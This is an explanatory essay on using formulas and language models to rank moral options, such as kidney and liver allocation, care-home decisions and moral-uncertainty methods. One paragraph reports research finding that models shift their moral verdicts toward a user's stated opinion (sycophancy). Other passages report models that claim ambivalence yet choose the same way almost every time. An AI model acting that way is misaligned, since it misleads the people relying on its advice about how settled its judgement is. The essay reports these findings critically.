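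Most participants liked giving each feature a weight, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. Their explanations often didn't fit fixed weights. Half of them used thresholds or something similar. One person counted whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Some thought that time on the waiting list mattered only once it reached about five years, and others gave weight to dependents only if the patient or the children were young. A model like Noothigattu and colleagues' can't represent any of this, because it gives the second child the same weight as the first, regardless of the other features.

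Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, but later began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and several wanted more information. A survey that makes people pick a patient records none of these doubts. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) is also about who should get a kidney, but it studies indecision. Earlier work, including Freedman's, looked only at cases where people strictly prefer one patient. A program that learns only from forced choices has no examples of when it should abstain.

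Larger studies have measured how often people's answers change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the cases in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The larger of their two experiments analysed answers from 52 people. Participants almost never departed from their usual choice on the three cases where nearly everyone agreed, but did so 12 to 14% of the time on the three controversial cases. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

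Haste doesn't seem to explain these inconsistent choices. On the controversial cases, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they stuck to it. They wavered most when their other answers suggested that the two patients were close by their own standards.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. In the larger experiment, simple linear models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 83% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of different people agreed on 78%, and models of an invented person who followed one rule perfectly agreed on 89%. The comparison isn't exact, because the models of different people were trained on more answers, which probably raised their agreement. Still, it suggests that answers from one session are an unreliable basis for a model of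 someone's values.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Models trained on individuals made more mistakes about the least stable participants than about the most stable, by 16 percentage points for one type of model. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew with time since training.

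Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they really thought. A designer would want to ignore the first kind of change and follow the second. Choices alone don't show which one happened, but people's reasons might. Some newer systems, such as the Habermas Machine, start from people's written opinions instead of their choices between cases.

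This instability probably matters less in large groups than in small ones. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out when the program merges the models, and with a million voters it probably does. Suppose 60% of a large population favours one patient, and 13% of the people on each side give the opposite of their usual answer. Recorded support then falls only to 57%. But if 25 stakeholders are split 13 to 12, the same rate means about three unusual answers, which is enough to reverse the result. Modelling each stakeholder from many comparisons, as in the food project, reduces this risk, but it can't remove a change that many people share, such as simplifying their answers when they get tired.

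### Popular judgements and right ones

Even if we could elicit people's moral judgements perfectly, a popular judgement could still be wrong. The Moral Machine's characters differ in gender, fitness and profession, so the averaged weights can make any of these affect who dies. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should count. In the kidney interviews, almost everyone said without prompting that features such as race, gender and religion should be irrelevant. When people choose between detailed cases, their choices may therefore give weight to features that they would reject on principle.

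One reply is that a group's judgement may be better than any single member's. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Vincent Conitzer and others, which suggests that individual people's moral mistakes could be "washed out in the aggregate." This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging preserves a prejudice that most voters share.

A better reply is that a procedure can be legitimate even if the majority is wrong. A hospital has to give the last bed to someone, even though experts disagree about what justice requires. If one programmer chooses the weights, a patient who is refused the bed can fairly ask why the programmer's view should prevail. If the procedure counts everyone's judgement equally, the hospital can answer that no one's view got special treatment.

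The quality of that answer depends on who voted and whether they knew what they were voting for. Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, and its original purpose was to study how people make such decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues only later realised that they could use the data to automate decisions, so the visitors hardly authorised a policy for cars. The participants in the food project came closer to authorising a policy, since they built their models to shape the service's decisions.

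Legitimacy also has limits, because a fair vote can still violate someone's rights. Noothigattu and colleagues hope to add ethical and legal principles to their system over time, and to use the public's choice where the principles don't settle the matter. This is close to what Greene and colleagues wanted. If a program were allocating the last intensive-care bed, a principle could rule out considering race or gender, and the public's judgements could determine how much waiting time should count against expected benefit. But someone still has to decide which features to rule out, and the 20 people in the kidney interviews couldn't agree on whether a patient's criminal record should count.

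## What do language models do when asked to rank options?

Unlike the earlier programs, a language model has no written formula to inspect. A hospital board could type in two options for a bad winter, cancelling planned operations or sending patients two hours away, and get a ranking with several paragraphs of reasons. But nobody can look up how much the journey affected the ranking. To find out, someone has to change the length of the journey, keep everything else the same, and ask again many times.

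A model's stated reasons are a poor guide to how close its ranking was. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes research in which chatbots rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult, then made the same choice in almost every trial. They always put human safety ahead of the environment, education and employment. David Kidd, whom Harvard interviewed about the research, called their ambivalence "purely superficial". Today's chatbots seem far more open than the early model Delphi, which gave labels such as "disgusting". But a board that reads a careful paragraph on each side may think the ranking was close when the model would have given the same answer almost every time.

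### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used repeated questions to work out what nine models prioritise. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and three versions of Gemini. The researchers presented the study at a conference in June 2026 but released a first version in May 2025, so none of these models is recent.

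Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney. The instructions said that a patient who did not get it would probably die within a year. The team took the pairs and people's choices between them from three earlier studies: *Indecision Modeling*, Freedman's work on kidney exchange, and Boerstler's work on whether people's answers stay the same.

The first 14 pairs varied the patients' age, their number of child dependents, and how much they drank before their diagnosis. In nine pairs, only one of these differed. The team put all 14 pairs to each model 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models disagreed with each other about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually picked the patient with fewer dependents, while GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models picked the one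 with more when nothing else differed.

In one pair, neither patient drank, but one was 32 with two dependents and the other was 18 with none. GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time. A committee that consulted only one of these models would get a firm answer and no sign that another model would choose the other patient.

The second test used Freedman's eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The team ranked the types by how often each won when paired with the others. Every model had the same top two and bottom two as the 289 people, but the middle of the ranking differed. People tended to put youth ahead of light drinking, and many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models ranked all four younger types above all four older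 ones. Badea's layered system would do the same if someone put age alone in the top layer, though nobody made that choice for DeepSeek. People made more exceptions and might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious health condition.

The third test used Boerstler's cases. The models matched people's answers when one patient was clearly the stronger candidate. In several of the controversial cases, most models picked the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

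These differences don't show that the models were wrong. One version of the headline for Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) said that AI "disagrees with human doctors", but the study did not compare the models with doctors. ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026), which reprints the university's press release, describes the participants as having "no specified medical training". The study doesn't show whether transplant doctors would agree with the public or with the models.

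### Offering the models a coin to flip

Dickerson and colleagues also repeated the first 14 pairs with a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it far more often than the models did, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it more than the other models. The team tried replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "I need more information" and two other phrases, but the models still rarely chose the third option, so allowing a model to abstain is not enough to make it do so.

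The models' answers also varied less than people's when there was no coin. Across the 14 pairs, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. Llama 3.3 went against its own usual choice in only 0.24% of its answers (two of 840), and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in about 6%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because each model was asked 60 times, while the human answers came from many different people. One person asked 60 times would mostly repeat themselves too, as people in Boerstler's study did even on controversial cases.

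Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single model may advise everyone, so the spread of its answers should resemble that of human opinion. That is a good reason to worry about every hospital consulting the same chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is more rigid than a single doctor. The coin-flip result is stronger evidence of rigidity, because each person and each model had the same option to flip a coin.

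### What more training changed

The team then tried fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on examples of the desired answers. They used the choices of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs. They trained four smaller models on the first 30 choices from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested how well the models predicted the last ten. For comparison, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, on the same data.

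| Correct predictions | Two options: before | Two options: after | With a coin: before | With a coin: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Before this training, the models predicted choices between two options little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The training raised their accuracy by 15 to 19 percentage points. Nobody should expect 100%, because people disagree and the models weren't told whose choice they were predicting. But even the best model only matched the decision tree, which a hospital can print out and debate.

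Fine-tuning also got the models to flip coins, as people do when they are undecided, but often for the wrong choices. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came on choices where the person had picked a patient. In more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin, the models did not.

An easier method is to show a chatbot some of a person's past choices and ask it to answer as they would. The team tried this with 20 choices per person. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, but GPT-4o's fell from 61% to 57%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was 82% accurate. For a project like the Pittsburgh food service, where each stakeholder's model votes on their behalf, a simple model of each person therefore seems better than a chatbot given examples.

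### Does the wording change the ranking?

The order in which options or questions are presented often changes a language model's choice. When Dickerson and colleagues described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice in five of the 14 pairs of patients. Gemini 2.0 Flash was unaffected by this, but changed its choice in six pairs when the questions came in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't change at all. Nearly all the changes came in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents. When the team asked each question in a fresh conversation, so that the model couldn't see its earlier answers, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker of similar health by picking whoever was called Patient A.

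Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested order effects on five newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models had to say which of two wrongs, each described in one sentence, was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being, which made 21 pairs of principles. The team presented every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in total.

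The team read off the probability that the model gave to each answer before it wrote anything, instead of asking each question many times. They then checked whether each set of 21 answers fitted any ranking of the seven principles. A set failed if its judgements ran in a circle, as majority votes between pairs of plans can. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a ranking. When the team also required the model to give its answer a probability of at least 90% for every pair, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.

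Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a single flipped near-tie is enough to change a ranking of seven items. But some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second mildest. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels.

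Averaging a model's answers across both orders can hide its inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged across both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, this ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets, so the averages alone would wrongly suggest that these models had applied a settled order of values. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and models that reason before answering may do better. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the cases, and researchers haven't settled whether order affects models more.

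The wording of a question also affects the answer. PsyPost describes a study in which language models favoured inaction and said "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical. A council that asks "Should we close the day centre?" might get a different decision from one that asks "Should we keep it open?"

The language a model reads or reasons in can also change its verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen, on moral stories in English and Chinese. On one collection of stories, switching only the language of the story reversed from 12% (DeepSeek) to 28% (Ernie) of a model's verdicts. Switching only the language in which the model reasoned had effects of a similar size.

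The person typing the question can also sway the answer by giving an opinion. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how much models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, go along with the user. On moral questions, an opposing opinion from the user had an average effect of 12 to 13 percentage points, compared with no more than about 3 for insults and bare expressions of doubt. Phrasing also mattered for at least some models, and rewording the same mild objection changed its effect on Sonnet 5 by 20 points. If a committee's chair types the question and mentions which plan she likes, the model may repeat her opinion to the committee with better arguments.

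Models can also miss a changed fact when a case resembles a famous one. SciTechDaily's *This One Twist Was Enough to Fool ChatGPT* describes a test by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York. They took a well-known dilemma, in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, and changed it so that the parents had already agreed. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. This is a worse failure than an odd set of weights, because no moral view supports overriding a refusal that nobody made.

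### An ethics adviser built on language models

Some designers give language models a fixed procedure, hoping for better results. *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)* (Dutta Roy, 2025) proposes one for hospital ethics teams. The team first collects the medical facts, the patient's preferences and the family's story, partly through interviews. The system looks for a similar past case, then draws a "mattering map" of what the patient and family care about most. Next, it weighs the principles of Beauchamp and Childress. Finally, it lists the possible outcomes of each option and how likely they are. It can also consult other programs, including METHAD and Delphi.

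This would address a weakness of METHAD, whose 20 questions leave no room for a family's story. But BAIA has had almost no testing. Dutta Roy describes how it would handle two published cases. One involves a 68-year-old man with multiple organ failure whose family wanted everything possible done. The other involves conjoined twins, one of whom would probably not survive a separation. He doesn't give BAIA's recommendation in either case, or compare it with what an ethics committee would advise. He predicts that the system would reduce moral distress among staff, and names trials on real cases as the next step.

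It is also unclear what BAIA should do when the programs it uses give conflicting verdicts. METHAD's makers presented it only as a proof of concept, and Delphi's makers warned against using it for advice, so adding these programs' verdicts may not help much. General chatbots have had at least some testing on clinical cases. In the University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test*, a physician, an ethicist and a medical student tried five of them on three scenarios, including a decision about withdrawing care, and found them valuable but unable to make ethical decisions independently.

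### Predicting what a group would accept

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, uses language models differently, to help a group write a shared statement. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of how people reach understanding through discussion. Suppose the hospital board used it to discuss the two winter plans. Each member would write down an opinion. One language model would draft several statements that might represent the whole board's views, and a second would predict how each member would rank them. The system would use a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and show the board the winning statement. The members would then write criticisms, and the system would produce a revised statement for them to judge.

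The system makes predictions about the members and doesn't have to work out which plan is right. The members can point out when its predictions are wrong. If a chatbot ranks the plans by itself, the board can't check the ranking in the same way, because it has no set of correct answers about the ethics of cancelling operations.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes the original test as a large study in the United Kingdom in which participants rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, and that these included dissenting views as well as the majority's. That is a modest lead over an even split, and the system's own inventors ran the study. The study also measured whether people liked the statements, and it is easier to write a statement people like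 than to make a good decision. Every member of the board might endorse "patients' safety must come first" and still not know whether to cancel the operations.

Critics have challenged the aim itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by Tessler's team, offers a partial answer by suggesting that "common ground" could include a clear account of where the group disagrees, which would then set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. For the hospital board, a statement that everyone accepts the transfers except those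 of dying patients would be more useful than a vaguer one that everyone likes.

The machine also doesn't change how well informed people are. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it only looks for common ground among people who already know the subject. If the whole board underestimates how many patients the transfers would harm, the final statement will probably repeat the mistake. The procedure also takes effort, because participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. *Habermolt* proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them. Many more people could then take part, but the members would no longer read and correct each statement themselves, which would weaken the check that makes the original design attractive.

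## What does a single ranking hide?

Even a short formula can hide a lot from people who see only its result. Anderson and colleagues designed JEREMY to show users only the action or actions with the highest total. In the care home with six residents, the staff would have seen "quiet games" without learning that the games scored 3.0 and the late music 2.4.

Those totals depend on the numbers that the programmers chose for ordinary words. The staff thought the residents were "somewhat likely" to enjoy the games, and JEREMY turned that phrase into 0.5. If the phrase counted as 0.4, the games would score 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 and tie with the music. At 0.35, they would score 2.1 and the music would win. The ranking would change even though the staff had entered the same words about the same residents, because "somewhat likely" could reasonably mean either 0.5 or 0.35.

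The result in this example depends only on the ratio between the numbers for "very likely" and "somewhat likely". The sixth resident's strong dislike cancels out two people's mild enjoyment, so the music scores 3 times the number for "very likely". The games score 6 times the number for "somewhat likely". The music wins if the number for "very likely" is more than twice the number for "somewhat likely". The programmers made it 1.6 times as large, so the games win.

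Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?*, describe the same problem among analysts who build mathematical models for clients. The analyst decides how to represent likelihood, which voting rule to use and whether to add effects together, and the client usually can't control these choices. The client does agree to other, less technical assumptions, but probably without realising how much different ones could change the advice. The staff can't see the 0.5 in JEREMY's answer, just as a patient can't tell from their place in the UK's liver ranking that the formula covers only the next five years.

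### Three more residents

Suppose three more people move into the care home, and all of them like the music as mildly as the first five do. The music now scores 8 × 0.8 − 1.6 = 4.8, and the games score 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The music wins, although the score for the resident who hates it is still −1.6. Each newcomer adds 0.8 to the music and only 0.5 to the games, so the options tie at 4.0 with eight residents and the music moves ahead with the ninth.

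The total also doesn't reflect who bears the loss. If the home plays late music every Friday for a year, each evening scores 4.8 whether the same resident lies awake all 52 times or the residents take turns lying awake. Most people would think the first case much worse. The program's answer would be "late music" every week in both cases, so the staff couldn't use it to tell them apart.

Adding up the scores also assumes that one person's −2 stands for the same displeasure as another's. In the home with six residents, if the sixth hid her distress, the staff might enter "somewhat displeasurable" for her instead of "very displeasurable". The music would then score 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 and beat the games, although she would feel just as bad as before.

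Better questionnaires would not fully solve this. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) note that economists who study welfare face the same difficulty. Even if we knew how strongly each person preferred one option to another on their own scale, we would need more information to compare the scales. MacAskill and colleagues accept the common-sense view that we can make such comparisons, but they acknowledge that economists have argued about it a great deal.

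A program could avoid the comparison by rescaling everyone's scores so that each person's favourite option gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. In the home with six residents, five people would then give the music 1 and the games 0, and the sixth would do the reverse, so the music would win by 5 to 1. When there are only two options, this method is a majority vote, and the sixth resident's misery counts for no more than another resident's mild preference.

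### What the staff never entered

JEREMY compares only the options that its user types in. Suppose the musicians could come in the afternoon, when the ninth resident wouldn't mind the noise. Eight people would enjoy the music and nobody would suffer, for a score of 6.4. That beats both options on the list, but if the staff don't think of it, the program will still recommend late music.

The staff also decide whose feelings to enter. If late music would very likely annoy two neighbours somewhat, entering their annoyance would take another 1.6 points off the music's total, and the games would win by 4.5 to 3.2. Bellenguez and colleagues raise a similar question about studies of a new road or railway, where the economic benefit depends on which territory the analyst includes.

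A ranking doesn't show whether the top option is good, because a program that only compares options will put one of them first even if all of them are terrible. Bellenguez and colleagues ask whether a firm should compare its suppliers with each other or against a standard of quality.

Finally, JEREMY's output would look the same whether late music won narrowly or by a wide margin. Late music leads by only 4.8 to 4.5, and if one of the eight music lovers were described as only "somewhat likely" to enjoy the evening, its total would drop to 4.5 and tie. Printing the totals would help, but the staff would also need to know how easily those totals could change.

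### When the theory itself is in doubt

So far the staff have agreed to add up everyone's pleasure, but they may also doubt whether this is the right standard. MacAskill and colleagues call this moral uncertainty, and it can remain even when people know all the relevant facts. For example, a government might know exactly how a carbon tax would affect present and future people and still not know how to weigh their interests against each other.

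MacAskill and colleagues think that people should handle this kind of uncertainty as they would handle uncertainty about facts. We give each moral theory a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory also gives every option a score for its "choiceworthiness", meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. An option's expected choiceworthiness is

Σ (credence in the theory × the option's score under that theory)

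where Σ means adding up the results for all the theories. The best option is the one with the highest sum.

In the home with nine residents, let one theory count the total and another count only the person who fares worst. The total theory scores the music 4.8 and the games 4.5. The worst-off theory scores the music −1.6, for the resident who hates it, and the games 0.5, which is what everyone gets. If *p* is the credence in the total theory, then

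- the music scores 4.8*p* − 1.6(1 − *p*) = 6.4*p* − 1.6
- the games score 4.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 4.0*p* + 0.5

The music wins only if 2.4*p* is greater than 2.1, so *p* must be above 0.875. Someone who is 80% sure of the total theory should still choose the games, because the games' lead under the worst-off theory is 2.1, seven times the music's lead of 0.3 under the total theory.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people can sensibly assign probabilities to moral theories, even though each theory is either true or false and chance isn't involved. The thousandth digit of π is also fixed, yet someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is a 7. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that simply following the most probable theory can be reckless. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters a great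 deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Two of her three options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both, but it seems best because it avoids the risk of doing something terrible.

### Do moral theories share a unit?

The figure of 0.875 assumes that a point under one theory is worth the same as a point under the other. This seems natural in the care home, because both theories count the same points of pleasure. In a home with one resident, the two theories would agree on every option's score. But in a home where nine people all feel the same, the total is nine times the worst-off person's score. If we match the theories in that home instead, we multiply the worst-off theory's scores by nine, and the music wins only if *p* is above 0.984. Nothing in either theory determines which match to use.

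MacAskill and colleagues find the same problem with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, a theory that gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug adds nine years to someone's life. A utilitarian who counts years of life scores this as 9, whatever the person's age. A prioritarian might take the square root of the years a person lives. The drug scores 1 for a 16-year-old, because the square root rises from 4 to 5, but about 0.54 for a 64-year-old. So one prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian points for the younger patient and about 17 for the older one.

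Some philosophers conclude that we can never, or almost never, compare scores across theories. In Brian Hedden's example, someone could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, expected choiceworthiness favours the increase unless the person is more than 99.9999999916% sure that only average happiness matters. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such cases show only that some comparisons fail. If two utilitarians agree about humans and disagree only about whether animals count, it is natural to say that saving a human life is worth the same on both views, which gives them a shared unit.

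For theories without one, Ted Lockhart proposed treating all the theories' best options as equally good and all their worst options as equally bad. Andrew Sepielli objects that this is arbitrary, because we could just as well match the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise how widely each theory's scores spread around their average. If we apply either method to only the late music and the games, the two theories' leads become equal, and the music wins whenever *p* is above 0.5.

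The credence needed for the music to win is therefore 0.5, 0.875 or 0.984, depending on a step that philosophers haven't settled. If a program did this calculation and showed only the winner, the staff couldn't tell which figure it had used.

### A parliament of theories

The moral parliament is an attempt to avoid this step. Bostrom (2009) developed the idea with Toby Ord and described it in *Moral uncertainty* as a kind of metaphor. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain, trade support on different issues and vote, and one should do what the parliament decides. They act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a minority. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

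Suppose the staff have a credence of 0.6 in the total theory and 0.4 in the worst-off theory, and the musicians can come only in the evening. Someone suggests a shorter concert that ends before bedtime. Some of the eight music lovers would be less likely to enjoy it, but it would probably not bother the ninth resident.

| Option | Total | Worst-off resident | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
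| Late music | 4.8 | −1.6 | 2.24 |
| Quiet games | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.90 |
| Early concert | 4.7 | −0.2 | 2.74 |

If the 60 delegates for the total theory vote for late music and the other 40 vote for games, both groups expect a lottery. By their own standards, the lottery is worth 4.68 to the first group and −0.76 to the second. The early concert is worth 4.7 and −0.2, so both groups do better by agreeing on it. Expected choiceworthiness picks the games, even if we grant the shared unit. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) count this tendency to pass over compromises against expected choiceworthiness.

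They also like that a theory can't gain power just because it implies enormous stakes. Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate our decisions even if we thought it almost certainly false. In the parliament, it would get hardly any delegates.

But without the early concert, the delegates would have nothing to bargain over, so the late music would win by 60 votes to 40, however strongly the worst-off theory counted against it. The minority could do better if the parliament settled several matters at once, for example by giving way on the lunch menu in return for quiet nights. Newberry and Ord admit that this creates a dilemma. A parliament that decides one matter at a time can end up with a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series, but one that decides everything together would be too complicated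 to use. The parliament can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as majorities of voters can.

Bostrom himself called the model a bit underdetermined, and its details are still unsettled. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) studies the model using bargaining theory.

### One parliament, several answers

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built the Moral Parliament Tool to help donors choose between charitable projects. The tool represents each worldview as a set of numbers, mostly between 0 and 1, for how much things such as animals, future people, justice and avoiding risk matter. Each project has numbers for which of these things it promotes and how large its effects would be. The tool combines these numbers into a score for each project under each worldview. The user then fills the parliament with delegates and chooses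 a method for reaching a decision.

The team tried this with a parliament based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Utilitarians of various kinds held two-thirds of the seats. The nine projects covered global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The method that follows the most popular worldview favoured preventing catastrophes. Expected choiceworthiness split the money between shrimp welfare and AI, while ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp. Three other methods, including approval voting, spread the money across many causes. The delegates and scores were the same each time, so only the choice of method caused these differences.

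The scores were also uncertain. One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. When the team multiplied its assumed effects by ten, expected choiceworthiness went from ranking it poorly to favouring it, but approval voting still did not favour it. The team spent many hours on the numbers and found it hard to agree on them, even for a tool meant mainly for teaching. They also doubt that scores can properly represent moral views based on what is permissible rather than what is valuable. A donor who saw only the final allocation would know none of this, but the tool lets users change the numbers and the method and see how the results change.

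Delegates can stand for one person's doubts, but Rethink Priorities suggests that their number could also reflect how much weight different stakeholders should get. These uses differ, because a care home where 60% of the staff are sure of the total theory isn't the same as one where everybody is 60% sure of it. Sepielli's objection to Lockhart's proposal of equal influence is that people can be unfair to each other but not to a theory. When the delegates stand for real people, though, fairness is a good reason to give each of them an equal say.

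### The case for writing the formula down

The same problems arise if people who distrust these numbers let the care home's manager decide instead. If she chooses late music, she has judged that eight people's mild pleasure outweighs one person's misery. She has compared feelings she can't measure, ignored options that didn't occur to her and left out the neighbours. She may not realise she has done any of this, and nobody can rerun her judgement with 0.35 in place of 0.5.

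The best argument for formulas is that they can make ethical theory more precise, as Anderson and colleagues hoped programming ethics would. In the care home case, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find that one word about one resident decides the result. Bellenguez and colleagues say analysts should ask whether they could justify a technical choice in court or defend it against a rival analyst, which few managers could do for a hunch.

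But the argument works only if people can see the formula. The staff who read "quiet games" on JEREMY's screen know no more about its assumptions than they would about a manager's. And stating an assumption doesn't make it a good one. The manager can at least consider a promise of quiet nights, which the formula leaves out.

A formula also applies the same assumptions wherever people use it. If one manager cares too little about sleep, the residents of one home suffer, and an inspector may notice that it is noisier than others. But if 300 homes use a program whose makers gave sleep too little weight, an inspector who compares them won't notice a problem because they will all be equally noisy.

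## What happened when formulas ranked real people?

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the United Kingdom, has applied one formula, with the same assumptions, to most adults waiting for a new liver. It built the formula as a rationing tool, not as machine ethics. The formulas that Oregon used to rank medical treatments in 1990 and that Stanford's hospitals used to ration vaccines in 2020 were also rationing tools. But the makers of all three had to turn a view about what matters into a number, as JEREMY's makers did, and real people were waiting for the results.

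To rank patients for liver transplants, the health service first had to decide what the score should measure. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals that it considered. "Need" puts the sickest patients first, "utility" puts first those who would live longest after a transplant, and "benefit" puts first those who would gain the most time from one. The health service chose benefit. Suppose Ann would live three months without a transplant and four years with one, Ben would live one year without and nine with, and Cara would live six years without and twelve with. Ann would come first under need, Cara under utility, and Ben under benefit, because he would gain eight years.

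### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

When a liver becomes available, a program predicts how long each patient on the national list would live with that liver and how long they would live without a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score is the first number minus the second. The program uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if the answer is no, the offer goes to the next patient. For most patients, time spent on the list doesn't count.

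NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the purpose as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But the score counts only the next five years. Two invented patients, whose lifespans we somehow know in advance, show what this does:

| Patient | Years left without a transplant | Years left with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
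| Aged 30 | 3 | 35 | 32 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as much life from a transplant but gets half the score. With a transplant, both patients would outlive the five years, so both get a 5, and their scores differ only because of how long each would survive without one.

The real predictions follow this pattern. These are the typical (median) figures for patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, with synthetic data filling in what the records lacked:

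| Age | Predicted days without a transplant | Predicted days with one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |
| 60 and over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |

The two groups' predictions differ by 26 days with a transplant and by 598 days without one. Yet the groups were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease, which rely mainly on blood tests. An older patient could score high enough to expect an offer while still too well to qualify for the waiting list, but many younger patients had to become extremely ill before they could expect one.

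The UK's liver transplant formula predicts a quantity, called its target variable, that differs from what the formula is for. *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, argues that this gap often matters more for fairness than which facts a formula uses. The formula counts survival only up to five years, because its makers had no data beyond that. About 85% of patients live that long after a transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver is about four and a half years for almost everyone. The score therefore mostly measures need, although its makers had justified it over the old system by its ability to predict survival after the operation.

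### Why cancer seemed to lengthen life

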